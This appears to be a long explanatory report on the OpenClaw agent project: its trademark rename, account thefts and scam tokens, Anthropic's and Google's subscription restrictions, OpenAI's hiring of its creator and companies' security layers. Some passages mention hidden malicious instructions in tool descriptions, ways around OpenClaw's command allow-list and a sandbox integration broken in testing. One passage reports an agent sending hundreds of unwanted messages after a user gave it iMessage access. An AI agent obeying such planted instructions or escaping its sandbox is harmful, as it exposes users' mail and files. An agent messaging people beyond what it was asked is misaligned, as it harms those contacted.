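A trademark is useful only while people connect it with one source. If its owner tolerates similar names, the connection weakens, and a later defendant can argue that the owner has given up part of its rights. Waiting also makes renaming more disruptive for the other side. Clawdbot already had over 60,000 GitHub stars, and every new tutorial or video tied the name more firmly to AI agents. Anthropic seems to object routinely. By spring 2026, the trademark database Gleanmark listed eight proceedings involving the company before the American trademark board, all of them brought by Anthropic.

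Morales goes too far in claiming that Anthropic had to act against the project as it did. Anthropic could have licensed the name, or agreed that both sides could keep their names, perhaps with a notice that the two were unconnected. But a trademark owner is normally expected to supervise the quality of whatever it licenses its name to. A licence would have put Anthropic's name on a program whose security it didn't control, in the same week that researchers were finding exposed gateways.

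Clawdbot was good for Anthropic's business because people who ran it on Claude paid Anthropic to do so. Scientific American's reporter, for example, chose Claude when setting up the agent. Steinberger didn't charge for Clawdbot or sell a competing model, so some developers saw the trademark request as a large company punishing a volunteer who was bringing it customers. Others thought Anthropic was entitled to protect its name.

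The damage to Anthropic's reputation is hard to measure. Morales quotes David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, calling Anthropic's recent moves "customer hostile". The quote appears beside an account of the company's block on outside tools earlier in January, which began its limits on subscription access, so it may not be about the name. Morales also writes that some developers were moving to OpenAI's coding tools, but gives no figures. Steinberger praised Anthropic for writing to him kindly instead of sending a lawyer's letter. The request probably lost the company some goodwill, mainly because it came just after a dispute about access.

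### Stolen accounts and a fake token

Before the name change, cryptocurrency speculators had already created tokens named after the project, flooded its chat server and pressed Steinberger to accept a share of the trading fees. He refused. Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger* quotes him promising, "I will never do a coin."

The change gave them a chance to take account and package names. To move the project's X account, Steinberger had to release the old handle and then claim it again from a spare account. He had both browser windows open, but someone's script took the handle in the roughly five seconds between the two clicks. On GitHub, he renamed his personal account by mistake, and someone took the old name in about 30 seconds. Someone also took a package name on npm, a site from which programmers install code, while he was uploading the replacement. The thieves used the X and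 GitHub accounts to promote tokens and distribute malware.

According to Morph's *Clawdbot* (2026), a token called $CLAWD, launched from the stolen X account, reached a market value of $16 million within hours and later fell below $800,000. That fall of more than 95 per cent is close to the 96 per cent one-day crash that BeInCrypto reported for an unauthorised token. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so these figures don't show how much buyers lost. The reports differ on whether the first token appeared before or during the name change, and there may have been more than one. Other scammers used GitHub profiles to pose as the project's head of engineering.

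Friends at X and GitHub helped Steinberger recover the accounts, which took a few hours at GitHub and about a day at X. He told Fridman that he had been close to tears and had nearly deleted the project, but held back because other people had put time into it.

Anthropic didn't cause the harassment, and the platforms could have prevented the thefts by reserving a name for a while after its owner gives it up, but the rush of the first change also contributed to them. By the change to OpenClaw, Steinberger had learned from the first attempt, but he also had time to plan. He prepared in secret, invented decoy names and worked from a list of every account to secure. This time he kept the accounts, and scammers were left with imitations, including a copy of the website that served malware and, according to OpenClaw's documentation, a $OPENCLAW token that appeared within minutes.

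One condition of the settlement may have left users less safe. Steinberger said he had to hand the old domains to Anthropic and couldn't redirect visitors to the new site, so people following an old link would reach an error page. He worried that they would then search for the program and find a malicious copy. Anthropic had a reason to refuse a redirect, which would have kept a name that sounds like Claude pointing to someone else's product. A notice on the old page giving the new name would probably have met both concerns.

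### No mention of security

No public account gives security or safety as a reason for the request. The project's documentation attributes the request to "trademark stuff", and Scientific American reported that Anthropic wanted to avoid confusion. Anthropic could have raised security in the unpublished emails, but Steinberger has told the story several times without saying so, even though he talks freely about the security researchers who were bombarding him with messages in the same period.

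The new name did not change what the agent could do. In *Clawdbot Rebrands to Moltbot After Trademark Request From Anthropic*, Barnes assured existing users that the program would work as before. Moltbot kept the access users had given Clawdbot, such as to their email and files, and it could still run on Claude.

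## Anthropic and Google restrict the use of subscriptions

Anthropic first limited outside harnesses less than three weeks before its request about the name. It repeatedly changed or clarified its rules on subscription logins between January and October 2026, and Google restricted the use of its own subscriptions with outside harnesses in February. Both companies objected to agents running on flat-rate plans, but neither stopped anyone from running OpenClaw with an API key.

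### The January block and the February terms

Around 9 January, coding tools that ran on people's Claude plans stopped working. Most of the complaints concerned OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026) also recorded reports from users of Clawdbot, which had taken that name a week earlier. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, confirmed that the block was deliberate. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*, he wrote that Anthropic had tightened its "safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness."

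Shihipar gave technical reasons. He said outside harnesses produced unusual traffic and didn't send the usage data that Claude Code sends, so Anthropic struggled to diagnose errors, and users blamed the model for faults in the harnesses. The new filters had also banned some accounts by mistake, and Anthropic lifted the bans it knew of by 10 January. Shihipar promised a clearer policy on the login screen, which suggests that the existing one had been easy to miss.

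David Heinemeier Hansson's "customer hostile" remark was about this block, although Morales quoted it when discussing the trademark request. Others thought Anthropic had been lenient. VentureBeat quotes a developer known as banteg, who pointed out that the company could have closed the accounts or billed their owners at API prices.

Anthropic put the rule in writing in mid-February, though reports differ on the day. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026) is dated 18 February, while *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* (2026) gives a range of 17 to 20 February. Anthropic may have made two changes, since the second account refers to the consumer terms and Engineer's Codex describes an edit to the Claude Code documentation. The edited page barred using OAuth tokens from personal plans "in any other product, tool, or service".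 After an outcry, Anthropic said nothing was changing. That was defensible if the terms had always forbidden the practice, as Shihipar had said in January, but it left users unsure whether the company meant to enforce the rule. Many kept running OpenClaw on Claude plans until April.

### The cut-off of 4 April

Late on Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that Claude plans would stop covering third-party harnesses the next day, starting with OpenClaw. "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools," he wrote, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Subscribers could still run OpenClaw on Claude with an API key or through "extra usage", a pay-as-you-go charge on top of the plan.

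In an email to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), Anthropic blamed the "outsized strain" that these tools put on its systems. It offered a one-time credit equal to a month's fee, discounts of up to 30 per cent on prepaid usage, and the possibility of a refund. The credit was worth $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro Max and Team plans* (2026). Most users had only hours of notice. Steinberger had known for longer, because he and the investor Dave Morin had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change and persuaded it to wait a week.

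The announcement left it unclear whether subscribers could run OpenClaw through `claude -p`, a Claude Code command that carries out a single instruction unattended and then exits. OpenClaw could use this command to pass its work to Claude Code, so that Anthropic's own program handled the login. On 21 April, KOCPC (2026), a Taiwanese technology site, reported that OpenClaw's documentation now described this as "allowed again", citing Anthropic staff.

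Peter Steinberger wrote on the forum Hacker News that he had built on such use because Cherny had said publicly that it was fine. He had also turned off features that used too many tokens, including the heartbeat, which wakes the agent at intervals to look for work. Yet Anthropic kept blocking requests that contained parts of OpenClaw's system prompt. Steinberger wrote that renaming a few words would have got past the filter, but that he wasn't willing to do that. Several people replying to him complained that Anthropic made policy through its employees' posts on X. Their complaint was fair, because Anthropic's formal notices that month did not make clear whether subscribers could use OpenClaw this way.

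### The separate credit and the October update

On 13 May, Anthropic announced that from 15 June, automated use through OpenClaw, `claude -p` and similar tools would draw on a separate monthly credit instead of the plan's ordinary limits. Pro subscribers would get $20 a month and Max subscribers $100 or $200. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Anthropic would charge against the credit at API rates and that unspent credit would expire at the end of each month. Once the credit ran out, requests would stop unless the user had agreed to pay for more.

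This was an improvement for anyone who had given up on Claude plans in April, but a steep cut for people already working through `claude -p`, because a plan's ordinary limits were worth far more than its price. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, estimated that subscriptions had subsidised agents by roughly 15 to 30 times relative to API prices. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* described replies full of accusations of "gaslighting", some from people who said they were leaving for OpenAI, which let outside harnesses use its plans.

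The credit never took effect. Anthropic suspended it on 15 June, about two hours after announcing that it had gone live, according to 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a Chinese report published the next day. A notice in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits".

The word "still" is odd, given that Anthropic had supposedly ended this on 4 April. The notice most likely refers to apps that go through Anthropic's own software, as OpenClaw had been doing with some success since late April. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a blog post from 6 July, supports this reading. It reproduces a warning that Pi, another open-source harness, shows when a user logs in directly with a Claude plan. According to the warning, Anthropic bills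 such use by the token and doesn't count it against the plan.

The update of 7 October added a different kind of credit. Max, Ultra and Team subscribers now get a monthly sum to spend on the API, on top of their plan's limits. The plan table on Anthropic's website lists $100 for Max, $200 for Ultra, up to $500 for a Team and nothing for Pro. The credit works in any outside tool that accepts a Claude API key, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 noted in *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026), so subscribers can use it with OpenClaw. For someone signed in with a plan, `claude -p` still draws on the plan's limits, though the October notice, unlike the June one, doesn't mention third-party apps.

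### What a Claude subscriber can do now

As of November 2026, OpenClaw supports three ways of connecting to a Claude account.

| Connection | What the user pays | Position under Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw runs the user's own copy of Claude Code | Nothing beyond the plan until its limits, then API rates if the user opts in | Users may sign in to an unmodified copy with their own plan |
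| API key | API rates, less any monthly credit | Anthropic recommends this for outside products |
| Plan token saved in OpenClaw | Unclear: the June notice suggests plan limits, Pi's warning suggests API rates | Doubtful, because developers may not collect or store plan credentials |

The terms come from Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, which no longer contains February's ban on "any other product". It now reserves plan logins for Claude Code and Anthropic's other apps, and forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own software. It says plan limits assume "ordinary, individual usage", which may not cover an agent that runs overnight. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these terms without notice. A subscriber who runs OpenClaw through Claude Code therefore has permission, but it would be unwise to build a business on that permission. OpenClaw recommends an API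 key for shared or production work.

Users who choose the Claude Code route won't be charged unexpectedly. If Claude Code can't run, OpenClaw reports a failure instead of switching to the API. After subscribers use up their plan's allowance, they pay for further use only if they have turned on usage credits (described in Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*), which are separate from the monthly API credits.

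In November, Anthropic also began testing a way for people to pay for a third-party app's use of Claude from their own account without giving the app an API key. According to 钛媒体's *Claude关联计费测试上线，第三方应用AI消费能“按需结算”*, users must cap their monthly spending at $50 or less while an app is in testing. This billing is also metered, so it makes payment more convenient but doesn't bring back the flat rate.

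### Prompt caching

A model has to process all the text in a call before it writes anything. When an agent makes dozens of calls for one request, each call repeats nearly all the text from the previous one. With prompt caching, the developer's servers save the results of processing that text and reuse them for the next call.

The saving depends on the harness. A model processes each token based on the tokens before it, so the stored work can be reused only up to the first point where the new text differs from the old. If a harness changes a line near the top, such as the current time, the servers must process everything after it again. The stored copy also expires after five minutes at Anthropic's standard rate, so an agent that runs only every half hour cannot reuse it.

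A request might need 20 calls, each starting with the same 100,000 tokens. OpenClaw lists Claude Opus 5.5's prices per million tokens as $4 for ordinary input, $5 to store text for five minutes and $0.20 to reuse it. Leaving out the model's replies and any new text, the first call with caching costs $0.50 and the other 19 cost $0.02 each, for a total of $0.88. Without caching, every call costs $0.40, for a total of $8, so a harness that defeats the cache costs about nine times as much for the same work. Anthropic doesn't publish its own computing costs, but it probably wouldn't sell reused text at a twentieth of the normal rate unless reuse saved it a lot.

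API customers pay for that waste themselves, but Anthropic pays for it on flat-rate plans. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic built Claude Code and Cowork to reuse as much text as possible, while OpenClaw and similar tools often didn't. Cherny sent the project some patches to improve this, according to *Anthropic OpenClaw billing raises AI cost questions*. By November, OpenClaw kept its system prompt fixed and added changes at the end, at least for users with an API key. Programmers could therefore fix poor caching, though the volume of work that people give an agent is harder to reduce. Poor caching makes a better case for a temporary limit than for a permanent one.

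### A month of heavy use

After the April change, a Forrester analyst measured what the assistant cost at metered rates. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* puts the figure at $25 to $50 a day for coding, reviewing documents, reorganising files and summarising large archives. That comes to $750 to $1,500 over 30 days. The analyst had a Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month depending on its size. At API prices, Anthropic would have supplied tokens worth roughly 4 to 7.5 times the fee on the $200 plan, or 7.5 to 15 times the fee on the $100 plan.

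This result comes from one self-described demanding user, but it is plausible. It is well above Anthropic's estimate that an average developer uses $100 to $200 a month in API tokens in Claude Code, and below Zed's estimate of a 15- to 30-fold subsidy, which presumably describes people who use up their limits.

Some published figures are much higher. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) put a full day of autonomous use at $1,000 to $5,000 but gave no source. Even the lower figure would mean $30,000 a month, 150 times the price of the $200 Max plan. Plans had usage limits all along, and if Zed is roughly right, that plan would have reached its limit at about $6,000 of usage. An API customer could conceivably spend $1,000 in a day, but a subscriber could not have cost Anthropic that much day after day.

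API prices also include Anthropic's margin, if any, so its actual loss on the Forrester analyst was smaller than the gap. Heavy users of Anthropic's own product could be expensive too. In January, VentureBeat quoted a Hacker News user who thought it was easy to use more than $1,000 of tokens in a month of Claude Code.

### Google and Antigravity

Antigravity, Google's coding platform, gives subscribers an allowance of Google's AI model, Gemini. Some OpenClaw users ran their agents on this allowance by connecting them through an Antigravity login. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* dates Google's first restrictions to between 12 and 14 February. In *[Urgent] Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity* (2026), a paying customer complained on Google's developer forum that the company had suspended accounts without warning, and that neither its terms nor its marketing had clearly ruled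 out open-source tools. Some affected users paid $250 a month for Google's AI Ultra plan.

Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, responded on X that a "massive increase in malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for other customers, VentureBeat reports. He wrote that Google had limited capacity and had needed a quick way to shut these users out, though he acknowledged that some of them hadn't known they were breaking the terms. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), he said Google had targeted accounts where most of the activity came from outside Antigravity, over 90 per cent in many cases.

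Mohan said that only Antigravity was affected and that Gmail, Photos and other services still worked, but several users reported losing their whole Google account or their access to Gemini's command-line tool. One posted an email from Google about a disabled account. It cited only a policy violation and didn't mention OpenClaw, so it doesn't show whether using OpenClaw was the reason. Steinberger announced that OpenClaw would drop its support for Google.

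On 27 February, Google restored access for everyone whose account it had restricted for using third-party tools, going further than Mohan's earlier promise to eligible users. It kept the rule, however, and updated its FAQ to name OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code as tools that people may not use with an Antigravity login. It directed users to an API key from Google's AI Studio or Vertex instead. Google also promised clear steps for getting an account back in future.

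VentureBeat saw a competitive motive, because Google's crackdown became news about a week after OpenAI announced that it had hired Steinberger. The dates don't support this well. If the suspensions began between 12 and 14 February, they started on or before the day of the announcement. Google's FAQ also banned Claude Code, which had nothing to do with OpenAI.

### Capacity and fair notice

A company can offer generous limits on a flat-rate plan at a low price because most customers don't come close to using them. An agent on a timer doesn't take breaks as people do, so it can reach the limit every week. When computing capacity is short, this heavy use forces the company to turn away paying customers, or to raise the price or tighten the limits for everyone. Anthropic had already tightened its limits at peak hours before April. Charging separately for the heaviest kind of use is arguably fairer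 to subscribers who ask Claude a few questions a day.

This is a good argument for charging more for heavy use, whichever program is responsible. But Anthropic based its April restriction on who had made the harness, so even light OpenClaw users lost the flat rate while heavy Claude Code users kept it. Some Hacker News readers suggested limiting how fast any one login can use the service instead. The May plan was more consistent because it would have metered Anthropic's own `claude -p` in the same way as OpenClaw and kept ordinary limits for interactive use.

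Neither company appears to have published how much of its capacity these agents used. The Next Web cited 135,000 running OpenClaw instances to illustrate the scale, but that number matches SecurityScorecard's February count of machines exposed to the internet. It doesn't show how many of them used Claude or how many of those used it on a personal plan.

Both companies also argued that their terms already forbade the practice. They were probably within their rights, since nothing obliges a company to let other people's software run on its discounted plan. But they handled notice badly. Anthropic tolerated the practice for months, then gave customers hours to adjust, though it offered a credit and a possible refund. Google suspended users before giving an explanation.

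### Steinberger's charge

Steinberger thought the cost argument was a pretext. The Next Web reported that after the April announcement, he accused Anthropic of copying popular OpenClaw features into its own "closed harness" and then shutting out open-source tools. By then he was working for OpenAI, Anthropic's direct competitor, but he had also built OpenClaw and spent months dealing with Anthropic over it, so his complaint deserves a factual answer.

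The charge of copying doesn't fit Claude Code. VentureBeat dates its release to early 2025, many months before work on OpenClaw began, and Steinberger built the first version of OpenClaw on it. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, is closer to what OpenClaw does, and it was on the market by early 2026. Anthropic's paid plans now also include scheduled tasks and memory, two features that distinguished OpenClaw from a chatbot when it appeared. Proving copying would require knowing which features Steinberger meant and when each came out, but his post, as quoted in the press, doesn't name any. Even similar features might not be copied, since a company that sells agents would eventually want them to run on a schedule.

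The order of events also weakens his argument. Anthropic began blocking outside harnesses in January, when Clawdbot was barely known and OpenCode was the main target, so it can't have been reacting then to OpenClaw's success or to Steinberger's job at OpenAI. Still, the April cut-off was much firmer than any earlier restriction, and OpenClaw was the first harness Anthropic named.

Anthropic's earlier conduct makes his suspicion easier to understand. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's supply of Claude models, giving the rival coding tool less than a week's notice. Windsurf's founder, Varun Mohan, defended Google's own restrictions eight months later. OpenClaw brought Anthropic customers, but it also made them easier to lose, because they could swap Claude for another model in a settings file. Anthropic had good commercial reasons to prefer that they use Cowork.

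Cost and competition probably both played a part. The capacity shortage is enough to explain the limits on heavy automated use, and it explains why Anthropic was willing to meter its own `claude -p`. It doesn't fully explain why the April rule exempted Anthropic's products entirely. The rule gave those products a large price advantage. In mid-April, a user could run Cowork for a flat fee but had to pay API rates to use OpenClaw, unless the workaround through Claude Code happened to be working.

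### Users' safety

In their public explanations, neither company cited the safety of the people running OpenClaw. Shihipar talked about debugging and support, Cherny about capacity, and Mohan about the quality of service for other customers. VentureBeat remarked at the time that Google hadn't presented its move as a security issue. Shihipar came closest to a safety argument when he pointed out that usage data was missing. Such data might help a developer notice an agent that had gone wrong, but he raised its absence as a problem for technical support.

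Both companies could have cited security risks to justify the restrictions. By mid-February, researchers had reported tens of thousands of exposed gateways and hundreds of malicious skills. But a change in billing would have done little about either problem, because an API key replaces only the credential used to pay for the model. A deployer who switched to one on 4 April kept the same agent, with the same access to email and files and the same ability to run commands.

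OpenClaw's documentation specifies that OpenClaw still controls tool approvals when Claude Code does the work, so the deployer, rather than Anthropic, determines through its settings what the agent may do without asking.

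## OpenAI, Microsoft and Chinese companies adopt the project

While Anthropic and Google were limiting what their subscriptions covered, OpenAI hired Steinberger, gave money to his project and let people run OpenClaw on their ChatGPT plans. Microsoft, NVIDIA and several Chinese companies built OpenClaw into their own products. The Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks.

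### Steinberger joins OpenAI

Steinberger announced on his website, steipete.me, on Saturday 14 February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. He had just spent a week in San Francisco talking to the major model developers and had seen some unreleased research. He could imagine OpenClaw becoming a huge company, but he had already spent 13 years building a company and wasn't excited by the idea. He next wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use." He thought this would require a much broader change, more thought about safety and access to the newest models. He thought joining OpenAI was the fastest way to achieve it.

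Sam Altman confirmed the hire on X the next day. He wrote that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" as an open-source project and that OpenAI would continue to support it (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger would work on the next generation of personal agents. Altman expected such agents to become central to OpenAI's products (National CIO Review, *OpenClaw Creator Joins OpenAI as Autonomous Agents Go Mainstream*). OpenAI did not buy the project, and Steinberger later wrote on X that the company had hired him, not OpenClaw.

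Altman and Steinberger both promised a foundation and open-source code. Steinberger added that the project would stay independent and that he wanted it to support even more models and companies. In the quoted remarks, Altman didn't mention support for competitors' models. Steinberger also wrote that OpenAI already sponsored OpenClaw and had made strong commitments to let him spend time on it. Neither man named a sum or explained who would make decisions at the foundation.

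OpenAI knew it was associating itself with a risky program. Mijares Torres reported that an OpenClaw agent had sent hundreds of unwanted messages after a user gave it access to iMessage. Security experts were also warning about agents that can see private data, read material from strangers and send messages out, a combination one researcher called the "lethal trifecta". OpenClaw had all three properties, as will almost any useful personal assistant. Steinberger's remark about safety concerned the agent he hoped to build next, and neither he nor Altman announced a specific fix for the one people were already running.

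### The OpenClaw Foundation

The foundation took several months to set up. *OpenClaw Foundation*, personal notes on a talk Steinberger gave on 17 April, records that it was almost operational but still struggling to get set up with an American bank. OpenClaw announced the finished organisation in the summer. It is a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. It has no shareholders and can't pay out profits, so OpenAI can donate to it but can't own it.

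The foundation's chair, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer, is Dave Morin, the investor who had joined Steinberger in lobbying Anthropic before the April cut-off. The foundation's announcement doesn't list the rest of the board. It names four major donors: Offline Holdings, Lobster Computer Company, the University of Michigan and OpenAI. Morin founded the investment firm Offline Ventures, so Offline Holdings may be connected with him. Michigan is the largest donor and has opened an institute for research on agents, which will be the project's academic home.

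The foundation hasn't published the size of any donation, so it is impossible to calculate how much it depends on OpenAI. If the foundation's ranking is by money, OpenAI gave less than Michigan. But OpenAI also helps pay for running models and has supplied Codex Security, a tool for finding flaws in code. Losing all of OpenAI's support at once could hurt the foundation more than losing a larger donation from a university.

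No public document gives OpenAI a board seat or a veto. Its influence comes through Steinberger, who works for OpenAI and still makes the technical decisions at OpenClaw. OpenClaw's *Peter Steinberger*, a page on the foundation's website, lists him as its "Clawfather". At OpenAI he leads Claw Labs, a team that works on improvements shared between the two. According to notes on his April talk, OpenAI deliberately limits its contributions so that the project doesn't look as if OpenAI controls it. If that is accurate, it limits how much code comes from OpenAI, but an OpenAI employee still has the final say on code from everyone else.

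The best protection against OpenAI taking over is probably the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. If OpenAI took the project in a direction its other users disliked, they could develop their own copy, but without the name, ClawHub or the foundation's staff. That would be a real setback. Companies the size of Microsoft or Tencent could easily manage it, but individual users would have to rely on one of them to keep a copy going.

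The foundation has used its money to hire its first full-time team, ten people including six engineers, for a project that volunteers had previously maintained. Companies also lend staff. Tencent added full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, has a team that includes one of the core maintainers, and it became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). The foundation reports working with more than 30 organisations, some of them in councils on subjects such as how agents should identify themselves and how to test them. It wants OpenClaw to be "the Switzerland of AI", a neutral project that every developer's model can connect to.

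### ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenClaw

OpenAI's rule on subscriptions is much simpler than Anthropic's. According to OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026, OpenAI "explicitly supports" using its subscription login in outside tools. MindStudio's *OpenClaw's Creator Joined OpenAI* reports that a login route through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, appeared in OpenClaw's documentation soon after the hire. On 1 May, Altman announced that people could use OpenClaw with every paid ChatGPT plan.

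MindStudio, which sells its own tools for building agents, presents this as an immediate result of hiring Steinberger. But Altman's announcement came 11 weeks after the hire and four weeks after Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw on Claude plans. Competition for Anthropic's unhappy customers explains the timing at least as well. Both explanations could be true, since employing OpenClaw's author made it easier to offer those customers something that worked.

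At first, ChatGPT subscribers could choose between two programs to run the exchange with the model, OpenClaw's usual harness, PI, or Codex. OpenClaw later made Codex the default for OpenAI's models, as it explained in *OpenAI Models in OpenClaw, Done Right*. Codex now keeps track of the conversation, condenses it when it gets too long, and provides the tools for editing files and running commands. OpenClaw still handles the chat apps, the assistant's personality and memory, scheduled jobs and its own tools.

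In the earlier example of the man whose brother asks about an iPad, OpenClaw would still receive the man's message and send the brother a reply. Codex would manage the steps in between, passing the model's requests to the right tool and the results back to the model. To send the reply, the model now has to call a messaging tool. Previously, OpenClaw could post whatever text the model finished with, which was awkward when an agent in a group chat had nothing to add.

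The Codex route also shortens what the model reads, because the model can search for a tool and load its description when needed instead of receiving a full description of every tool at the start. The maintainers have built an experimental version for other developers' models, but they haven't turned it on by default because they aren't yet sure it works reliably with all of them.

By November, Anthropic had arrived at a similar arrangement, in which OpenClaw runs the subscriber's own copy of Claude Code. Both companies keep their own software between OpenClaw and the model. That should reduce the waste from badly built prompts, one of the problems behind Anthropic's restrictions, but it doesn't limit the heavy use by agents that work all night. OpenAI seems to have accepted that use. It also gave its permission clearly and in public, while Anthropic's customers had to follow employees' posts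 to find out what was allowed.

OpenAI still controls who gets this access. OpenAI's help page *Sign in with ChatGPT* says that some partner apps can ask to use the allowance included in a person's plan, and that the person can limit how much each app uses. Developers who aren't participating partners can't rely on this offer. OpenClaw users have a firmer promise than most, but OpenAI could withdraw it, as Anthropic did.

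### How OpenAI protects its own agents

OpenAI also runs persistent agents inside the company. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, its 2026 post for developers, lists the protections it combines: trusted control-plane services, Codex sandboxing, auto-review, agent identity and observability.

A control plane is the part of a system that manages the rest, for example by deciding what an agent may access. If the control plane runs on trusted services that the agent can't alter, an agent that has read hostile text can't give itself new permissions. Auto-review sends proposed actions that would otherwise need a person's approval to an automatic reviewer. An agent with its own identity uses its own account instead of an employee's, which makes it easier to restrict the agent and to tell its actions apart from the employee's. Observability means keeping records that let staff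 work out what the agent did.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes in more detail how the company applies two of these protections to Codex. Employees' copies of Codex must run in a sandbox, where they can either only read files or also write to approved folders. A central internet policy allows the sites Codex is expected to need, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. If a hidden instruction tricked Codex into trying to send files to an attacker's server, this policy would probably stop the request.

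An ordinary OpenClaw user has few of these protections without changing the settings.

| Protection | At OpenAI | OpenClaw by default |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Required for Codex | Off |
| Internet access | Codex reaches expected sites, and unfamiliar ones need approval | Whatever the user's machine can reach |
| Review of risky actions | Auto-review | Off unless the deployer turns it on |
| Identity | The agent has its own | Usually the user's own accounts |
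| Control over permissions | Trusted control-plane services | The gateway on the user's machine |
| Records | Observability for the company's staff | A transcript on the user's disk |

OpenClaw's default network security has improved. According to OpenClaw's *Why OpenClaw*, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine unless the deployer changes this, and it cannot be opened to a network without a working login. These two rules would have prevented many of the exposed control pages that researchers found in January. OpenClaw also rejects any attempt by a single command to escape to the main machine while a sandbox is running, but this helps only people who have turned the sandbox on.

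The maintainers argue that the gap is a matter of configuration. OpenClaw's documentation describes a single product that can run as a personal assistant on a laptop or as a locked-down system for a team. According to the documentation, the defaults suit people running OpenClaw for themselves, and they don't need to do anything. The project deserves credit for not charging for safety features. But someone who wants help with email doesn't have staff who can write network policies and read logs, as OpenAI does.

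Some of the difference is reasonable. OpenAI has unusually valuable secrets to protect, and a hobbyist running OpenClaw on a spare computer with nothing important on it may not need six layers of protection. Most people's everyday laptops need more protection than that spare computer, because they hold a logged-in mail account and perhaps a bank login. Auto-review looks like the easiest protection to add. The Codex route already supports it, so ChatGPT subscribers wouldn't have to install anything. OpenClaw leaves it off to keep unattended work practical, and each review would presumably add some delay and use some of the subscriber's allowance.

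### OpenAI's always-on agents

In autumn 2026, OpenAI launched its own version of the assistant that Altman had talked about in February. Wired had reported in August that OpenAI was testing a "Persistent mode" for Codex. According to Slashdot's summary of the report, *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), the agent would keep working until someone put it "to sleep", and would set itself new tasks based on information it had about the user. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes a service for developers, released on 10 September, that runs cloud agents on the Codex harness for days at a time. OpenAI manages the harness and offers sandboxes on its own servers.

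The consumer product, called dots, followed on 29 September at DevDay, OpenAI's conference for developers. Each dot is an always-on agent with its own computer in the cloud, according to slabb in *Always-on agents arrived this week. Here's the gate for what they read*. Much of this resembles what OpenClaw users had been building themselves since the winter, often with a rented server or a spare Mac. It is unclear how much Steinberger contributed to dots.

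A cloud computer removes some of OpenClaw's worst risks. A dot that downloads malware doesn't put it on the user's laptop, and the user has no gateway to leave open by mistake. Hostile text remains a risk because, as slabb points out, a dot working overnight reads inboxes and software tool descriptions that nobody has checked that day. He cites the security company Invariant Labs, whose early scans found hidden malicious instructions in the tool descriptions of about 5.5 per cent of the tool servers it examined. Those servers use a common standard called MCP and were not specific to dots, so the figure describes material that dots may encounter and doesn't measure how often they obey it.

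### Microsoft, from "virus" to Scout

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February 2026. Like a virus, OpenClaw can act on a computer with the user's own rights. The same month, Microsoft's security researchers advised organisations to treat OpenClaw as untrusted code, keep it off ordinary work computers, and test it only on an isolated machine with its own limited accounts.

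By May, Microsoft was testing an OpenClaw-based desktop program called ClawPilot on its own staff, in an effort known as Project Lobster. At Build, its annual developer conference, it announced Microsoft Scout, a set of always-on business agents that run on OpenClaw's code. The foundation says Scout agents have their own identity and the security controls that large companies expect. Nadella now spoke of "enterprise grade Claws". Microsoft also contributes code to the main project and is working with it on a Windows app.

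This only partly reversed Microsoft's February guidance, which objected to running the agent on a normal work computer with an employee's credentials. Giving the agent a separate identity meets part of that objection. Having described the free version as a virus, Microsoft was also in a good position to sell a safer one. Its contributions to the shared code matter more to ordinary OpenClaw users than Scout does, because Scout's business controls protect only people whose employers buy it.

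### NVIDIA's NemoClaw

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, launched NemoClaw at its GTC conference in March. One command installs OpenClaw together with NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models and a security layer called OpenShell. Users with the right hardware can run everything privately.

OpenShell sits between the agent and the machine. According to NVIDIA, it controls how the agent runs, what it can see and do, and which model receives its requests. It can run OpenClaw, Claude Code or Codex inside it without changes to their code. This is a better place to set limits than OpenClaw itself, where researchers kept finding ways around the list of permitted commands. A flaw in OpenClaw would not automatically give an attacker the whole machine, because OpenShell would still enforce its own rules. But those rules have to be written well, because an agent with permission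 to read someone's email and send messages can still leak the email.

According to notes on Steinberger's April talk, NVIDIA assigned engineers to strengthen OpenClaw's code, and he "promptly broke" the NemoClaw sandbox integration in half an hour. It is unclear from the notes whether he escaped from the sandbox or only stopped it working. He knew the program better than anyone, and the test was early enough that NVIDIA has had time to fix the problem.

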